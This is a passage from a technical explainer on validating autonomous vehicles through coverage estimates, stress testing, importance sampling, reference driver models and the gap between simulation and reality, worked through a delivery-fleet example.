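*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the combined probability of all the unseen kinds the "missing mass". Similar reasoning gives the share of future encounters that will involve kinds seen once. It is about twice the number of kinds seen exactly twice, divided by the total number of encounters. If 12 kinds appeared twice, that is 24/5,000, or 0.48%. Including the unseen kinds, nearly 0.8% of future encounters would involve something the fleet has met at most once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) develops this idea for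 machine learning by estimating how much of a system's future use will fall in conditions for which the system has too few examples. The company could use such an estimate to decide where vehicles should stop instead of relying on what they have learned.

The estimate of 0.3% is less certain than it looks. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit for a Good-Turing estimate when the testers fix the sample size in advance. For 95% confidence and n encounters, it is

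estimate + 2.41 × √(ln(80)/n)

With 5,000 encounters, the limit is 7.4%, which is cautious because it has to hold however common or rare the different kinds are. Shrinking the added margin to 0.3 percentage points would take about 2.8 million encounters, or nearly eight years for the fleet. If the company checks the estimate every week for a year and wants all 52 limits to hold at once, the limit at 5,000 encounters rises to about 10%.

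The rule also gives only a total. A missing 0.3% could be one fairly common event that the fleet happened not to meet, or thousands of very rare ones, which is the heavy tail again. The estimate also depends on how the testers define a kind. If they sort every encounter on the same street into ten broad groups, each group will soon have many examples and the estimate will fall to zero.

### When new failures stop appearing

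Testers often plot how many kinds of failure they have found and stop when the curve flattens. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns this habit into a rule for simulators that generate traffic that reacts to the vehicle under test. Testing may stop when a recent batch of runs has added almost no new conditions or kinds of failure and the estimated failure rate has a narrow enough range. The rule also requires that few of the runs be simulator errors and that no mandatory condition remain untested.

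Much of the work is deciding which runs count. A tester may request a scenario with a pedestrian on a rainy night and get one with cars in daylight, which doesn't test how the system handles pedestrians in the rain. In one set of 1,219 events that looked dangerous, 690 were false alarms, such as a vehicle braking hard because a road on the simulated map was disconnected. Cui and colleagues compared ways of choosing 100 events from that set.

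| How they chose the 100 events | Share of conditions and pairs covered | Real failures | False alarms and invalid events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous first | 9% | 100 | 0 |
| Widest coverage first | 24% | 17 | 58 |
| The combined WM-Cov score | 23% | 99 | 0 |

Testers who pick the most dangerous events find many failures, but the failures are similar. If they pick only for coverage, they fill the categories with events that didn't challenge the vehicle.

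On another set, which they built to imitate such a simulator's output, the combined method met the stopping rule after 66 runs. Choosing for coverage alone took 109 runs but ended with wider coverage. Choosing for danger also stopped early, after covering only a narrow range of conditions. Its curve flattened because it kept sampling the same sort of event.

The rule depends on testers recognising duplicates. Counting a repeated failure as new keeps the curve rising, and counting a new one as a repeat flattens it. In a check of 141 labels by Cui and colleagues, exact agreement was only 41%, mainly because of disputes over duplicates. They don't claim that 66 runs, or any other number, is enough to show that a vehicle is safe.

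The delivery company could be misled in the same way without a simulator. Suppose it tests only on weekdays and finds 40 new kinds of event in the first week, then 18, 7, 2 and none in the weeks after. The curve is now flat, and the Good-Turing estimate is close to zero. On the first Saturday of service, a market fills one of the streets with stalls, trolleys and people walking in the road. Both methods described weekdays correctly, but the company could not use them to predict events on a day it had never sampled.

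The company could partly fix this by keeping a separate curve for each type of day, street and weather, and testing until all of them flatten. It would then notice that the Saturday curve was empty. It would still have to ask residents, shopkeepers and the council what else happens in the district, because five weeks of testing can miss a market held twice a year, even if the tests cover every day of the week.

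## Choosing how hard to stress the system

The delivery company's testers can make almost any scenario harder by having the pedestrian step out later, wetting the road or dirtying the camera. The Department of Defense says in its 2025 guidebook that a result is little use as evidence if the testers already know that the system will fail the test or pass it easily. They should therefore use large batches of quick tests to find the conditions where the outcome is in doubt, and save the slow, accurate tests for those.

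Information theory gives a rough measure of the difference. A run with an even chance of failure carries one bit of information, while a run with a 1% chance carries about 0.08 bits, or a twelfth as much.

### Finding where failures begin

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a delivery vehicle travelling at 25 mph on a dry road. The vehicle always stops if the person is 40 metres away and never does at 10 metres. To find where failures begin, the testers keep everything else the same and try the midpoint, 25 metres. If the vehicle usually stops, they try 17.5 metres next, and if it usually doesn't, they try 32.5. Five such steps narrow the 30-metre range to less than a metre. With ten runs at each step, the search takes just over eight hours, compared with more than two days for ten runs at every metre from 10 to 40.

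The monitor calculates the boundary as 21.2 metres. If the testers find it at 27 metres, the vehicle may be reacting half a second late or braking too weakly, and they should be able to tell which from its logs. If they had also wet the road and dimmed the lights, they wouldn't know which change was responsible. They should change one difficulty at a time, then repeat the search in rain, where the calculated boundary is 26.4 metres.

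A vehicle can pass a hard case and still fail an easier one, so the testers should also run some randomly chosen cases from the easy side of the boundary. If the vehicle fails 5% of the easy cases, 59 random runs give a 95% chance of catching at least one failure.

Software can search across several kinds of difficulty at once for conditions where a small change makes a simulated system behave very differently. The Department of Defense recommends using the results to choose real-world tests, but warns that the search needs a simulation that is representative enough.

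### Searching for the likeliest failure

A boundary search works only on difficulties that someone has thought of. Another approach is to have a program choose what goes wrong. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied this approach to prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. The version it tested tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

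A program that looks for any collision will find plenty of useless ones, since an oncoming car can always swerve into the vehicle's lane at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing looks instead for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. For ACAS X, it worked like this:

1. The simulator places two aircraft where they could come into conflict.
2. At each step, the search program chooses how the pilots fly, using a statistical model based on radar records of real flights.
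3. The simulator runs the collision-avoidance software, moves the aircraft and reports how probable the pilots' manoeuvres were.
4. The search program scores the run. A near mid-air collision earns a large bonus, and any other ending loses points according to how far apart the aircraft stayed. Improbable manoeuvres also lose points.
5. The search program returns to promising points in earlier runs and tries different continuations, while still giving some attention to those it has seldom tried.
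6. After 2,000 runs, it reports the one with the highest score.

A miss by 600 feet scores better than a miss by 6,000, so the penalty for a miss guides the search even before it has found a collision. The penalty for improbable manoeuvres uses logarithms, which means that adding the penalties is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Two manoeuvres with probabilities of 1/10 and 1/100 have base-10 logarithms of −1 and −2, which add up to −3, the logarithm of their combined probability of 1/1,000. The most probable sequence therefore has the highest total.

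Lee and colleagues couldn't see inside the ACAS X software or save its state partway through a run. To return to an earlier point, they replayed the run from the start with the same random numbers.

### What the search found in ACAS X

In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Lee and colleagues found such an event in 18 of 100 searches with two aircraft and in 25 of 100 with three. Ordinary random simulation of the two-aircraft cases found none in the same computing time.

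These percentages are not collision rates, because the search was designed to pick unfavorable chance events. In a separate set of almost six million simulated encounters, a later prototype had a near collision about 1.7 times in 10,000, which was 20% less often than TCAS, the system it was due to replace.

Several of the two-aircraft failures depended on timing. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to an instruction, and the aircraft sometimes crossed in altitude during that delay. An instruction to climb then sent the lower aircraft back towards the other. In other cases, a pilot first flew hard against the instruction, or one aircraft turned sharply while the other descended fast. Lee and colleagues judged many of these combinations to be very rare in real flying.

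One of the failures involving three aircraft revealed a design weakness. The systems agree in pairs which aircraft should climb and which should descend, so each of three aircraft could receive conflicting messages from the other two. All three then received the same instruction about how fast to climb, and they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

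Finding a failure doesn't always justify changing the design. If a pilot suddenly climbs towards an aircraft passing overhead, an earlier warning might help, but warning earlier would also cause more unnecessary warnings on ordinary flights. The designers need to know how often such failures happen before they can decide whether to make the change.

The 82 two-aircraft searches that found no near collision are weak evidence of safety, because they may have missed one that was possible from those starting positions.

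Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. Of 27,000 sequences, they found 28 in which only ACAS X failed. When they reversed the search, they found 39 in which only TCAS failed. The delivery company could use the same method to search each quarterly software update for situations that the old version handles and the new one doesn't.

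Flight tests couldn't have covered these cases. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that cost, schedule and safety limit developmental flight tests to a few scripted encounters in which the aircraft can stay safely apart throughout.

### Running hard cases and weighting them back

Stress can also help to estimate how often a system fails in ordinary use. Let P(x) be the probability of encounter x on the street, and let A(x) be 1 if the vehicle fails in that encounter and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability per encounter is

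p = Σ P(x)A(x)

where Σ means adding up over all possible encounters. If testers draw n encounters at their natural frequencies, they will see about pn failures, and the typical relative error in their estimate is about 1/√(pn). An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. If the vehicle fails once in a million encounters, that takes 100 million runs, or about 1,900 years on the company's test track.

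Importance sampling can need far fewer runs. Testers draw the encounters from a different distribution, Q(x), which contains more of the hard ones, and multiply each failure by a weight, W(x) = P(x)/Q(x), which was one-thousandth for the hidden children. The average result is

Σ Q(x) × A(x) × P(x)/Q(x) = Σ P(x)A(x) = p

The Q(x) cancels, so the average is the same as in ordinary sampling.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out very late in one encounter in 10,000, and the vehicle fails in one in 100 of those encounters and in no others. Its overall failure probability is then one in a million. If the testers run only late-pedestrian encounters, they weight each failure by 1/10,000 to estimate that overall probability. They still need about 100 failures for a 10% error, but they get them in about 10,000 runs, which take 69 days.

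### When the weights are wrong

If pedestrians step out very late in one encounter in 2,000, rather than the assumed one in 10,000, the vehicle fails five times as often as the 69-day test suggests. More runs won't correct this error and will only make the wrong estimate look more precise.

The estimate is also too low if Q leaves out any encounter in which the vehicle can fail. Suppose the vehicle also fails in one ordinary encounter in 500,000, perhaps because it sometimes loses track of a pedestrian in plain view. Its true failure probability is then about three in a million, but a test with only late pedestrians would still give an estimate of one in a million.

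Including a few ordinary encounters makes the estimate correct on average over many tests, but the company will run only one, so this may not help much. If ordinary encounters make up 1% of the 10,000 runs, the testers will run 100 of them, with about a one in 5,000 chance of seeing any failure. Almost every test will therefore still give an estimate of about one in a million. If a failure does occur in one of those 100 runs, the testers must give it a weight of about 100, which raises the estimate to about one in 100.

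Testers can reduce this danger by including more ordinary encounters, which makes the test longer. They should also publish the largest weights, since an estimate that depends on one or two failures isn't reliable, no matter how many runs the test included.

### Background traffic trained to cause crashes

The late pedestrian is an easy case because the testers know which encounters are hard, but in traffic the danger may depend on what several drivers do over many seconds. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated vehicles to create that danger. They mostly drive like the people in recorded traffic, but at certain moments one may cut in or brake in front of the vehicle under test. A neural network sets the probability of such a move, and the testers use that probability to calculate the weights.

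Most driving is uneventful, so ordinary training would give the network very little to learn from. Feng and colleagues discarded the moments when no crash was near and joined the rest together. In one comparison, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all of them learned almost nothing.

The next table compares how many tests it takes to estimate the crash rate to within 30% with natural traffic and with the trained traffic.

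| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The real car was a Lincoln that ran Autoware, a free, publicly available driving program. It drove on closed tracks, and a simulation supplied the other vehicles to its software. The figure of 25 million tests in natural traffic is a calculation, since nobody drove them.

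In the 400-metre simulation, however, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million tests in natural traffic and got the same crash rate as with the trained traffic, within the precision of the tests. Such checks matter because one variant of the training gave a crash rate that was too low, which they could see by comparing it with the rate in natural traffic. A developer who uses the method because failures are too rare to count will not have that rate for comparison.

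The claimed speed-up of a thousand to a hundred thousand times does not include the work of training the traffic. It also covers only other vehicles' movements and the shape of the road. Feng and colleagues suggest that others could add conditions such as weather by collecting more data. The delivery company would also need data on pedestrians, including how often children run out from behind vans.

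### A driving test with graded difficulty

Members of the same group later combined both uses of stress in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes a "driver licensing test" of known situations, followed by a "driving intelligence test" that estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic.

The licensing test grades each case by how hard the vehicle must brake to avoid a crash. For the cut-in scenario, in which another car moves into the vehicle's lane, the braking each case requires was compared with how hard human drivers braked in a dataset of 11,701 recorded cut-ins.

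| Grade | Share of human drivers who braked at least that hard |
|---|---|
| Trivial | More than 80% |
| Low risk | 10% to 80% |
| Medium risk | 1% to 10% |
| High risk | Less than 1% |
| Infeasible | None in the recordings |

The testers leave out the trivial and infeasible cases and take the most samples from the high-risk ones. This closely follows the Defense Department's rule. But people seldom brake as hard as they can, so a good driver might survive some of the cases that count as infeasible.

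In simulation, a newer version of Autoware passed six of the 14 scenarios. It stopped for pedestrians at a crossing in all 50 cases, but hit them in 26 of 33 cases when they crossed elsewhere. In one of those 26, a low-risk case with the pedestrian 14.7 metres away, the software braked late and too gently. Liu and colleagues also cite a finding that more than 90% of autonomous vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

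A vehicle fails the licensing test if it crashes even once. The testers run each of the 723 cases in the 14 scenarios three times, for a total of 2,169 runs. A vehicle that crashes in one run in 1,000 would therefore fail the test 89% of the time. Yet a fault that appears in one run in ten of a single case has a 73% chance of not appearing in any of the three runs. A better rule would give doubtful cases more runs and allow a few crashes in the hardest cases.

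For the second test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town, in traffic that created danger more often than real traffic does. After weighting, its estimated crash rate was about three per 1,000 miles, or 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan's crash records. Those records probably omit many minor bumps, but even with a ninefold undercount, like the one in Goodall's figures, Autoware's rate would still be more than 100 times the human rate.

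The laps also exposed a fault that the fixed scenarios were unlikely to reveal. When another car edged into a small roundabout at one particular position, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. Its developers fixed the problem after Liu and colleagues reported it.

Liu and colleagues also tried the licensing test on a Tesla at a real test track, where it passed all ten cases they ran. This showed that the method works with a commercial car, but ten cases are too few to reveal much about the Tesla. Even a car that failed a quarter of such cases would pass ten in a row about 6% of the time.

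### Crashes that nobody could have avoided

Too much stress leads to false rejection. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres in front of a delivery vehicle travelling at 25 mph, even a vehicle with excellent brakes and fast perception will hit them. A hundred such tests would produce a hundred crashes but wouldn't separate a good vehicle from a bad one.

Li and colleagues argue that the designers of most tests based on critical situations don't first check how hard the vehicle can brake or accelerate, so they create situations it can't handle and then blame it for the crash. A common example is a simulated driver who suddenly cuts across the road. Li and colleagues would require even the hardest test to leave the vehicle some safe response within its normal abilities.

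Testers can screen out unfair cases by asking whether the situation could happen and whether anyone could have avoided the crash. Adaptive stress testing addresses the first question by favoring probable events. To answer the second, testers usually put a model of a competent human driver in the same situation and see whether the model also crashes.

### The driver model in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets requirements for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It includes a model of a skilled driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger when another car starts to cut in and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. Deceleration then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The automated system should avoid any crash that this modelled driver would avoid.

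The regulation doesn't apply this model to pedestrians, but the delivery company could do so using the same arithmetic. The model driver needs 24.3 metres to stop from 25 mph. The delivery vehicle brakes more gently but needs only 21.2 metres, because it reacts in half a second.

| Distance at which the pedestrian steps out | Delivery vehicle at 25 mph | Model driver at 25 mph | Model driver at 18 mph |
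|---|---|---|---|
| 12 metres | Hits at 19 mph | Hits at 25 mph | Hits at 16 mph |
| 17 metres | Hits at 13 mph | Hits at 23 mph | Stops |
| 22 metres | Stops | Hits at 13 mph | Stops |
| 25 metres | Stops | Stops | Stops |

At 22 metres, the filter is too lenient. If a fault made the vehicle react late and hit the pedestrian, the filter would exclude the crash because the model driver would have hit them too. The company should therefore also check each crash against what its own vehicle can do when it works properly.

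At 17 metres, both the vehicle and the model hit the pedestrian at 25 mph, so the filter again doesn't count the collision against the vehicle. But a careful driver might have slowed to 18 mph before passing the parked van, and would then have stopped in time. The comparison starts the model at the vehicle's speed when the pedestrian appears, so it can't show that the vehicle was going too fast for the street.

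The model's fixed reaction time is another weakness. Real drivers respond quickly when a car lurches in front of them and more slowly when it drifts, partly because they take longer to notice a problem. The model can only brake, while a real driver might steer away or ease off early. A later amendment to the regulation added an alternative model that brakes gently as soon as a situation begins to look risky, which partly addresses this objection. Both models are for motorway driving, so neither covers situations such as a child on a shopping street.

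### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's researchers built a reference driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict") that is never drunk, sleepy or distracted. It starts to respond once events clearly differ from what a driver would expect, so its reaction time depends on the situation. It reacts quickly if a car ahead brakes hard without warning, but waits longer, as a person would, if a car at a side road creeps forward.

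In 2022 Waymo reported simulations of a small set of real fatal crashes in Arizona. Either the model or Waymo's software replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model avoided 62.5% of the crashes, and Waymo's software avoided 75%.

Waymo's model represents a driver who always watches the road, which nobody does, so it is a harder standard than the average driver. It also handles reaction times better than the UN model. But someone still has to judge when events became surprising, and a judgement that is half a second late lets the model react half a second later. At 25 mph, that adds more than five metres to its stopping distance, and so excuses more crashes. Waymo has an interest in those judgements because it built the model and uses it to assess its own cars. Independent researchers should make them, ideally without knowing how the car performed.

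NIEON also represents a driver who is attentive but not necessarily cautious. Like the UN model, it shows how well a driver responds once a conflict has begun, but not whether a careful driver would have avoided it. For the parked van, the company needs a separate rule about speed.

### Excused crashes still count in the rate

A filter helps testers decide whether a vehicle failed a particular test, but they shouldn't use it to estimate a crash rate. Suppose the delivery company's simulations give 1.2 injury crashes per million miles, including 0.4 that the model driver couldn't have avoided. The company promised to have no more than one, counting every injury crash regardless of fault. The fleet is therefore over the limit, even though filtering out the unavoidable crashes would lower the rate to 0.8.

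Removing them would also make the comparison with the van drivers unfair, since the vans' record still includes such crashes.

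## Dividing tests between simulation, test tracks and real use

A simulated crash rate is useful only if the real vehicle would crash about as often in the same situations. *Fidelity* is how closely a simulation or staged test reproduces what matters in real operation. Simulation has the lowest fidelity of the company's tests, but it can cover far more cases. On the earlier figures, the delivery fleet meets a child stepping out from behind a parked van about once every two days. A hundred computers simulating this 30-second encounter at normal speed can run it 12,000 times an hour.

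The Department of Defense describes the choice between simulation, test tracks and real use as a trade-off between completeness and accuracy. Some methods can examine huge numbers of cases only by simplifying each one. The most accurate tests are too slow and expensive to cover many cases.

A simplified simulator can mislead testers in two ways, according to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies. If it is less demanding than reality, it creates *false confidence* because faults in the real vehicle never show up, and testers accept a faulty vehicle. It can also create *false alarms*, failures that the real vehicle wouldn't have, which lead testers to reject a good vehicle or work for weeks on faults that don't exist.

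### From software to the street

Makers of self-driving cars usually test in simulation first, then on private tracks and then on public roads, as *Mind the Gap!* (2021) describes. The delivery company would need a couple of extra steps.

In software simulation, the driving software runs on ordinary computers and controls a virtual vehicle. This can expose bad decisions, such as pulling out in front of a cyclist. Some driving software can't run faster than real time, so testers who want more runs in the same time may have to add computers.

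With *hardware in the loop*, the same software runs on the vehicle's own computer, which receives simulated signals. This can expose delays that would not appear on a faster office computer. If the vehicle's computer takes an extra 0.1 seconds when many pedestrians are in view, the vehicle travels another 1.1 metres at 25 mph before it brakes.

A closed track adds real tyres, brakes, sensors and weather. Low sun on a dirty lens may blind the camera in a way nobody thought to simulate. In *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, a real vehicle on an empty track responds to simulated traffic, as a Lincoln did in tests by Feng and colleagues. This tests real braking without putting anyone in danger, but the software may still be responding to simulated sensor data.

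Testers plan every event on a test track. Supervised street operation exposes the delivery vehicle to people whose actions testers don't control, while an attendant in a following car can stop the vehicle by radio. The company can then find events that were not on its test list and count how often the vehicle brakes unnecessarily. But when the attendant steps in, nobody learns whether the vehicle would have stopped by itself. Testers can replay the moment in simulation, if the simulator is good enough.

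Exercises with real users come last. Military testers put the system into a wargame or training exercise, where it works alongside the people who will use it. The delivery company could ask shopkeepers to load the vehicles, ask a fire crew to move one that is blocking a street, and switch off the traffic signals across the district. A shopkeeper might leave a compartment door open in front of a sensor, which the company's own staff would know not to do.

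Testers have to repeat these steps. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) explains that traditional equipment could move from testing parts to testing in operation without necessarily going back. A system that learns can change between those stages, so earlier results may no longer apply. The paper also notes that different military organisations run the stages with different aims, which makes the results hard to combine. The delivery company can avoid that problem by recording the same outcomes, such as the distance left after stopping, in every setting.

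### Large cheap batches first

The Department of Defense recommends building up from small parts, because a complete system can interact with the world in too many ways to test. The delivery company might start with the camera and the software that detects pedestrians, then test all the sensors together, the whole vehicle, and finally several vehicles at once. At each level, the testers would repeat the same cycle:

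1. Run a large, cheap batch of tests, then put the doubtful cases through accurate, expensive ones.
2. Check whether the expensive tests agree with the cheap ones.
3. If they disagree, find and repair the flaw, which is usually in the model behind the cheap tests, and run the affected batch again.
4. Add more parts or more difficult conditions, and start again.

Testing the parts separately is not enough, since new behaviour can appear when they work together. For example, two delivery vehicles that each give way correctly could meet in a narrow street and wait for each other indefinitely.

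This process saves expensive tests, but because the testers use the cheap tests to choose the expensive ones, they may never try a case that the simulator wrongly shows as easy. If every simulated street has a kerb, for example, the results give them no reason to test a vehicle on a track without one. They should therefore choose some of the track tests at random.

### One small car in four settings

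Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested the same small-scale car in simulation and in a real room, using two driving programs. One was a neural network, trained on real images, that steered directly from camera input. The other located obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path around them.

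Each program drove in a full simulation, a fully real test and two mixed settings. In the first mixed setting, the real car moved around the room but its software received only simulated sensor data. In the second, the software received real sensor data with virtual obstacles inserted. The car had to stay in its lane and avoid two obstacles. On an easy layout, both programs passed every run in all four settings. The table shows how many runs failed in the harder tests.

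| Test | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car and sensor data, virtual obstacles | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder layout, camera program | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder layout, depth-sensor program | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, camera program | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room, depth-sensor program | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

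The first row shows a false alarm, and the next two show false confidence. Including the easy layout, the simulation had five failures in 29 runs and the real car had seven. No test failed in both, although comparing only the overall failure rates would have suggested that the simulator was fairly good.

To find the cause of the depth-sensor program's failures, Lambertenghi and colleagues then bypassed its obstacle detection and gave it the true positions of the obstacles. All eight real runs and all eight simulated runs succeeded, so the fault lay in how the program perceived the obstacles. The simulator's physics also had errors, which made left turns about 45% too tight and braking distances about 12% too short. But those errors had little effect in this test, and improving the simulated steering would not have revealed the four failures.

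The samples are small. If four failures fell at random among eight real and eight simulated runs, all four would be in the same group about 8% of the time. The experiment with the true positions makes chance a less likely explanation for the second row, however. The car was also toy-sized and drove indoors, so the results may not carry over to a full-size vehicle.

### Trusting a simulator for one claim

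A simulator can predict braking distances well but be bad at predicting whether the camera will detect a child, so testers have to validate it for each claim they want it to support. Researchers don't always do this. In the 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 94% of the studies reported some measurement or validation, but only 61 of the 235 measured more than one of four things: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. More realistic simulated images don't by themselves show that the vehicle will pass and fail the same tests in simulation as in reality.

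To validate a simulator for a claim about stopping for pedestrians, testers would first decide what counts as a failure and how much the simulation and track results can differ. They would set this limit before testing because people who have just paid for a simulator tend to accept most differences. They would then pick cases at random from the conditions in the claim, run each one in simulation and on the track, and compare each pair of results. If the differences cluster in certain conditions, the simulator can't be used to support the claim in those conditions.

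The Department of Defense recommends comparing how much simulated and real measurements vary, as well as their averages. Suppose simulated vehicles always stop two metres short of a pedestrian, while real ones stop anywhere from four and a half metres short to half a metre past the pedestrian's position. Both could average two metres short, but some of the real vehicles would hit the pedestrian.

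### What the EU requires of a simulator

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. It covers goods vehicles that work within a predefined area, so it would probably apply to the delivery fleet in the EU. Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence if they show that the simulator is credible. The regulation divides credibility into five properties.

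| Property | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|
| Capability | What the simulation can do, and what risks come with using it |
| Accuracy | How well it reproduces the data it should match |
| Correctness | That its data and algorithms are sound |
| Usability | What training and experience its users need |
| Fitness for purpose | That it suits the operating domain and the assessment |

The manufacturer must list its assumptions, justify the difference it will tolerate between simulated and real results, and compare the two using suitable measures, such as when the vehicle starts to brake. It must also identify which settings affect the results most. If simulated stopping distances depend heavily on tyre grip, for example, the manufacturer needs good measurements of grip. If the simulation includes random events, testers must be able to repeat a run exactly.

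The manufacturer then estimates the uncertainty in the results and adds safety margins where needed. If the delivery company's simulated stopping distances could be wrong by a metre, the company shouldn't count a simulated stop with half a metre to spare as a pass. The last step is to define the "envelope", the range of uses for which the simulator can support approval. The manufacturer records all of this in a "simulation handbook", which it must keep up to date for as long as it uses the simulator.

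These requirements call for detailed documentation but don't specify how closely simulation and reality must agree in numerical terms. The manufacturer proposes the threshold, and the approval authority assesses the manufacturer's case for it. The authority may carry out its own physical tests, but the rules on simulators don't require it to. It also isn't allowed to overrule the manufacturer's judgement of its simulation team's expertise. An authority could still demand a great deal under these rules, but a lenient one could approve a well-written handbook without running any matched tests.

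*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation in March 2026, mainly to allow automated valet parking in unlimited numbers, but did not change the rules on simulators. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, in which a human driver stays responsible, has an annex on simulators with nearly the same title.

### Dividing the delivery company's tests

The company could divide its tests like this. The amounts are invented, and each track run takes ten minutes as before.

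| Setting | Amount | Time | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 655,360 runs | 55 hours on 100 computers | Run all 65,536 combinations ten times |
| Hardware in the loop | 1,200 runs | 20 hours | Check reaction times in the closest calls |
| Track, random cases | 300 runs | 50 hours | Measure disagreement with the simulator |
| Track, chosen cases | 300 runs | 50 hours | Run 30 doubtful cases ten times each |
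| Track, held in reserve | 200 runs | 33 hours | Investigate disagreements and check repairs |
| Supervised road driving | 20,000 miles | 40 days with 5 vehicles | Find unlisted events and count needless stops |
| Exercises with users | 5 days | 5 days | Try loading, emergencies and a signal failure |

The 800 track runs take about 17 eight-hour days. The company should do the random ones first, to check whether the simulator is right before relying on it to choose the doubtful cases.

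The road driving is far too short to measure the injury rate, and the vehicles would meet only about five children stepping out from behind vans. But if the vehicles stop needlessly once every 50 miles, the company will see about 400 such stops, enough to estimate how often they happen to within about 10%.

The company picks its random track runs from the 32,768 combinations with clear weather or rain, because its track has sprinklers but can't produce fog or snow on demand. Without matched track runs in fog and snow, it can use the simulator to look for faults in those conditions, but not as evidence that the vehicles handle them properly.

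Suppose a run fails if the vehicle hits the dummy or stops less than a metre from it. The company pairs each of the 300 track runs with one simulated run of the same case.

| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 282 | 8 |
| Fails in simulation | 2 | 8 |

The vehicle failed 16 times on the track but only 10 times in simulation. The company can use this difference to correct the failure rate from its full set of simulated runs, a method that *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies to robots. It is called *prediction-powered inference*, and in its simplest form the calculation is

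corrected rate = simulated rate in all cases + (track failures − simulated failures in the matched cases) / number of matched cases

If 4.0% of all the simulated runs in clear weather or rain failed, the corrected rate is 4.0% + 6/300, or 6.0%, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.1 percentage points. The track runs alone give 5.3%, with a margin of 2.5 points, and the company would need about 460 track runs to match the precision of the corrected estimate. The simulator therefore saves roughly 160 track runs, or 27 hours, which is a useful but modest gain. A simulator that agreed with the track more often would save more, while one whose results were unrelated to the track's would make the estimate less precise.

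The matched cases have to be a random sample, as in a similar method in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), so the company can't include its 300 runs of doubtful cases in the calculation. The 6.0% figure weights every combination equally, so it doesn't estimate how often the vehicles would fail on the street.

### When simulation and track disagree

Some disagreement between simulation and track is due to chance. If a vehicle fails a case half the time, a simulated run and a track run of that case will have different results half the time, even with a perfect simulator. The company should therefore run each of the ten disputed cases ten more times on the track, which uses 100 of the runs in reserve, and compare the results with those of repeated simulated runs.

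Suppose the disagreements persist, and six of the eight failures the simulator missed happened in rain at night. Only about 38 of the 300 random runs were in those conditions, so the simulator missed a failure in about 16% of them, compared with less than 1% of the other runs. The company should stop using simulated runs in rain at night as evidence, even though the simulator seems reliable in other conditions.

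The engineers then need to find the cause. As in the experiment with the small car, they can give the driving software the dummy's true position and repeat the track run. If the vehicle now stops in time, the simulator probably makes pedestrians too easy to detect. If the vehicle still stops too late, they should look at the simulated brakes or tyres.

Perhaps the simulated road doesn't reflect headlights when wet. After adding the reflections, the engineers should rerun the whole simulation, because the change could affect other night scenes. They should also choose the 30 doubtful cases again, since they used the faulty simulator to choose the first set. They need new track runs in rain at night to test the repair, because they used the old ones to make it. If 59 random runs produce no missed failures, the company can be 95% confident that the simulator misses a failure in fewer than 5%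 of such cases. These runs fit within the reserve.

After the company corrects the simulator, the vehicle will still fail in rain at night. The company has to fix that fault or keep its vehicles off the road in those conditions.

The two cases that failed only in simulation need the same care. The company should delete those failures as false alarms only if it can find the error in the simulator that caused them. Passing on the track is not enough, because a vehicle that fails one run in ten will usually pass a single track run, and would pass ten more in a row about a third of the time.

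## Recognising trials that were too easy

If a delivery vehicle passes all its trials and then hits a shopper in its first week of service, the company can look for similar situations in its test records.

| What the records contain | What probably went wrong |
|---|---|
| No test of that kind | The testers left a gap in coverage |
| Tests of that kind that the vehicle passed | The tests were easier than the real event, or there were too few of them |
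| Tests of that kind that the vehicle failed | Someone released the vehicle despite the result |

Every case also involves a design fault, and a supervisor may have missed a chance to prevent the crash. The records help to separate those failures from a failure of testing.

### A gun that met 141 of 163 specifications

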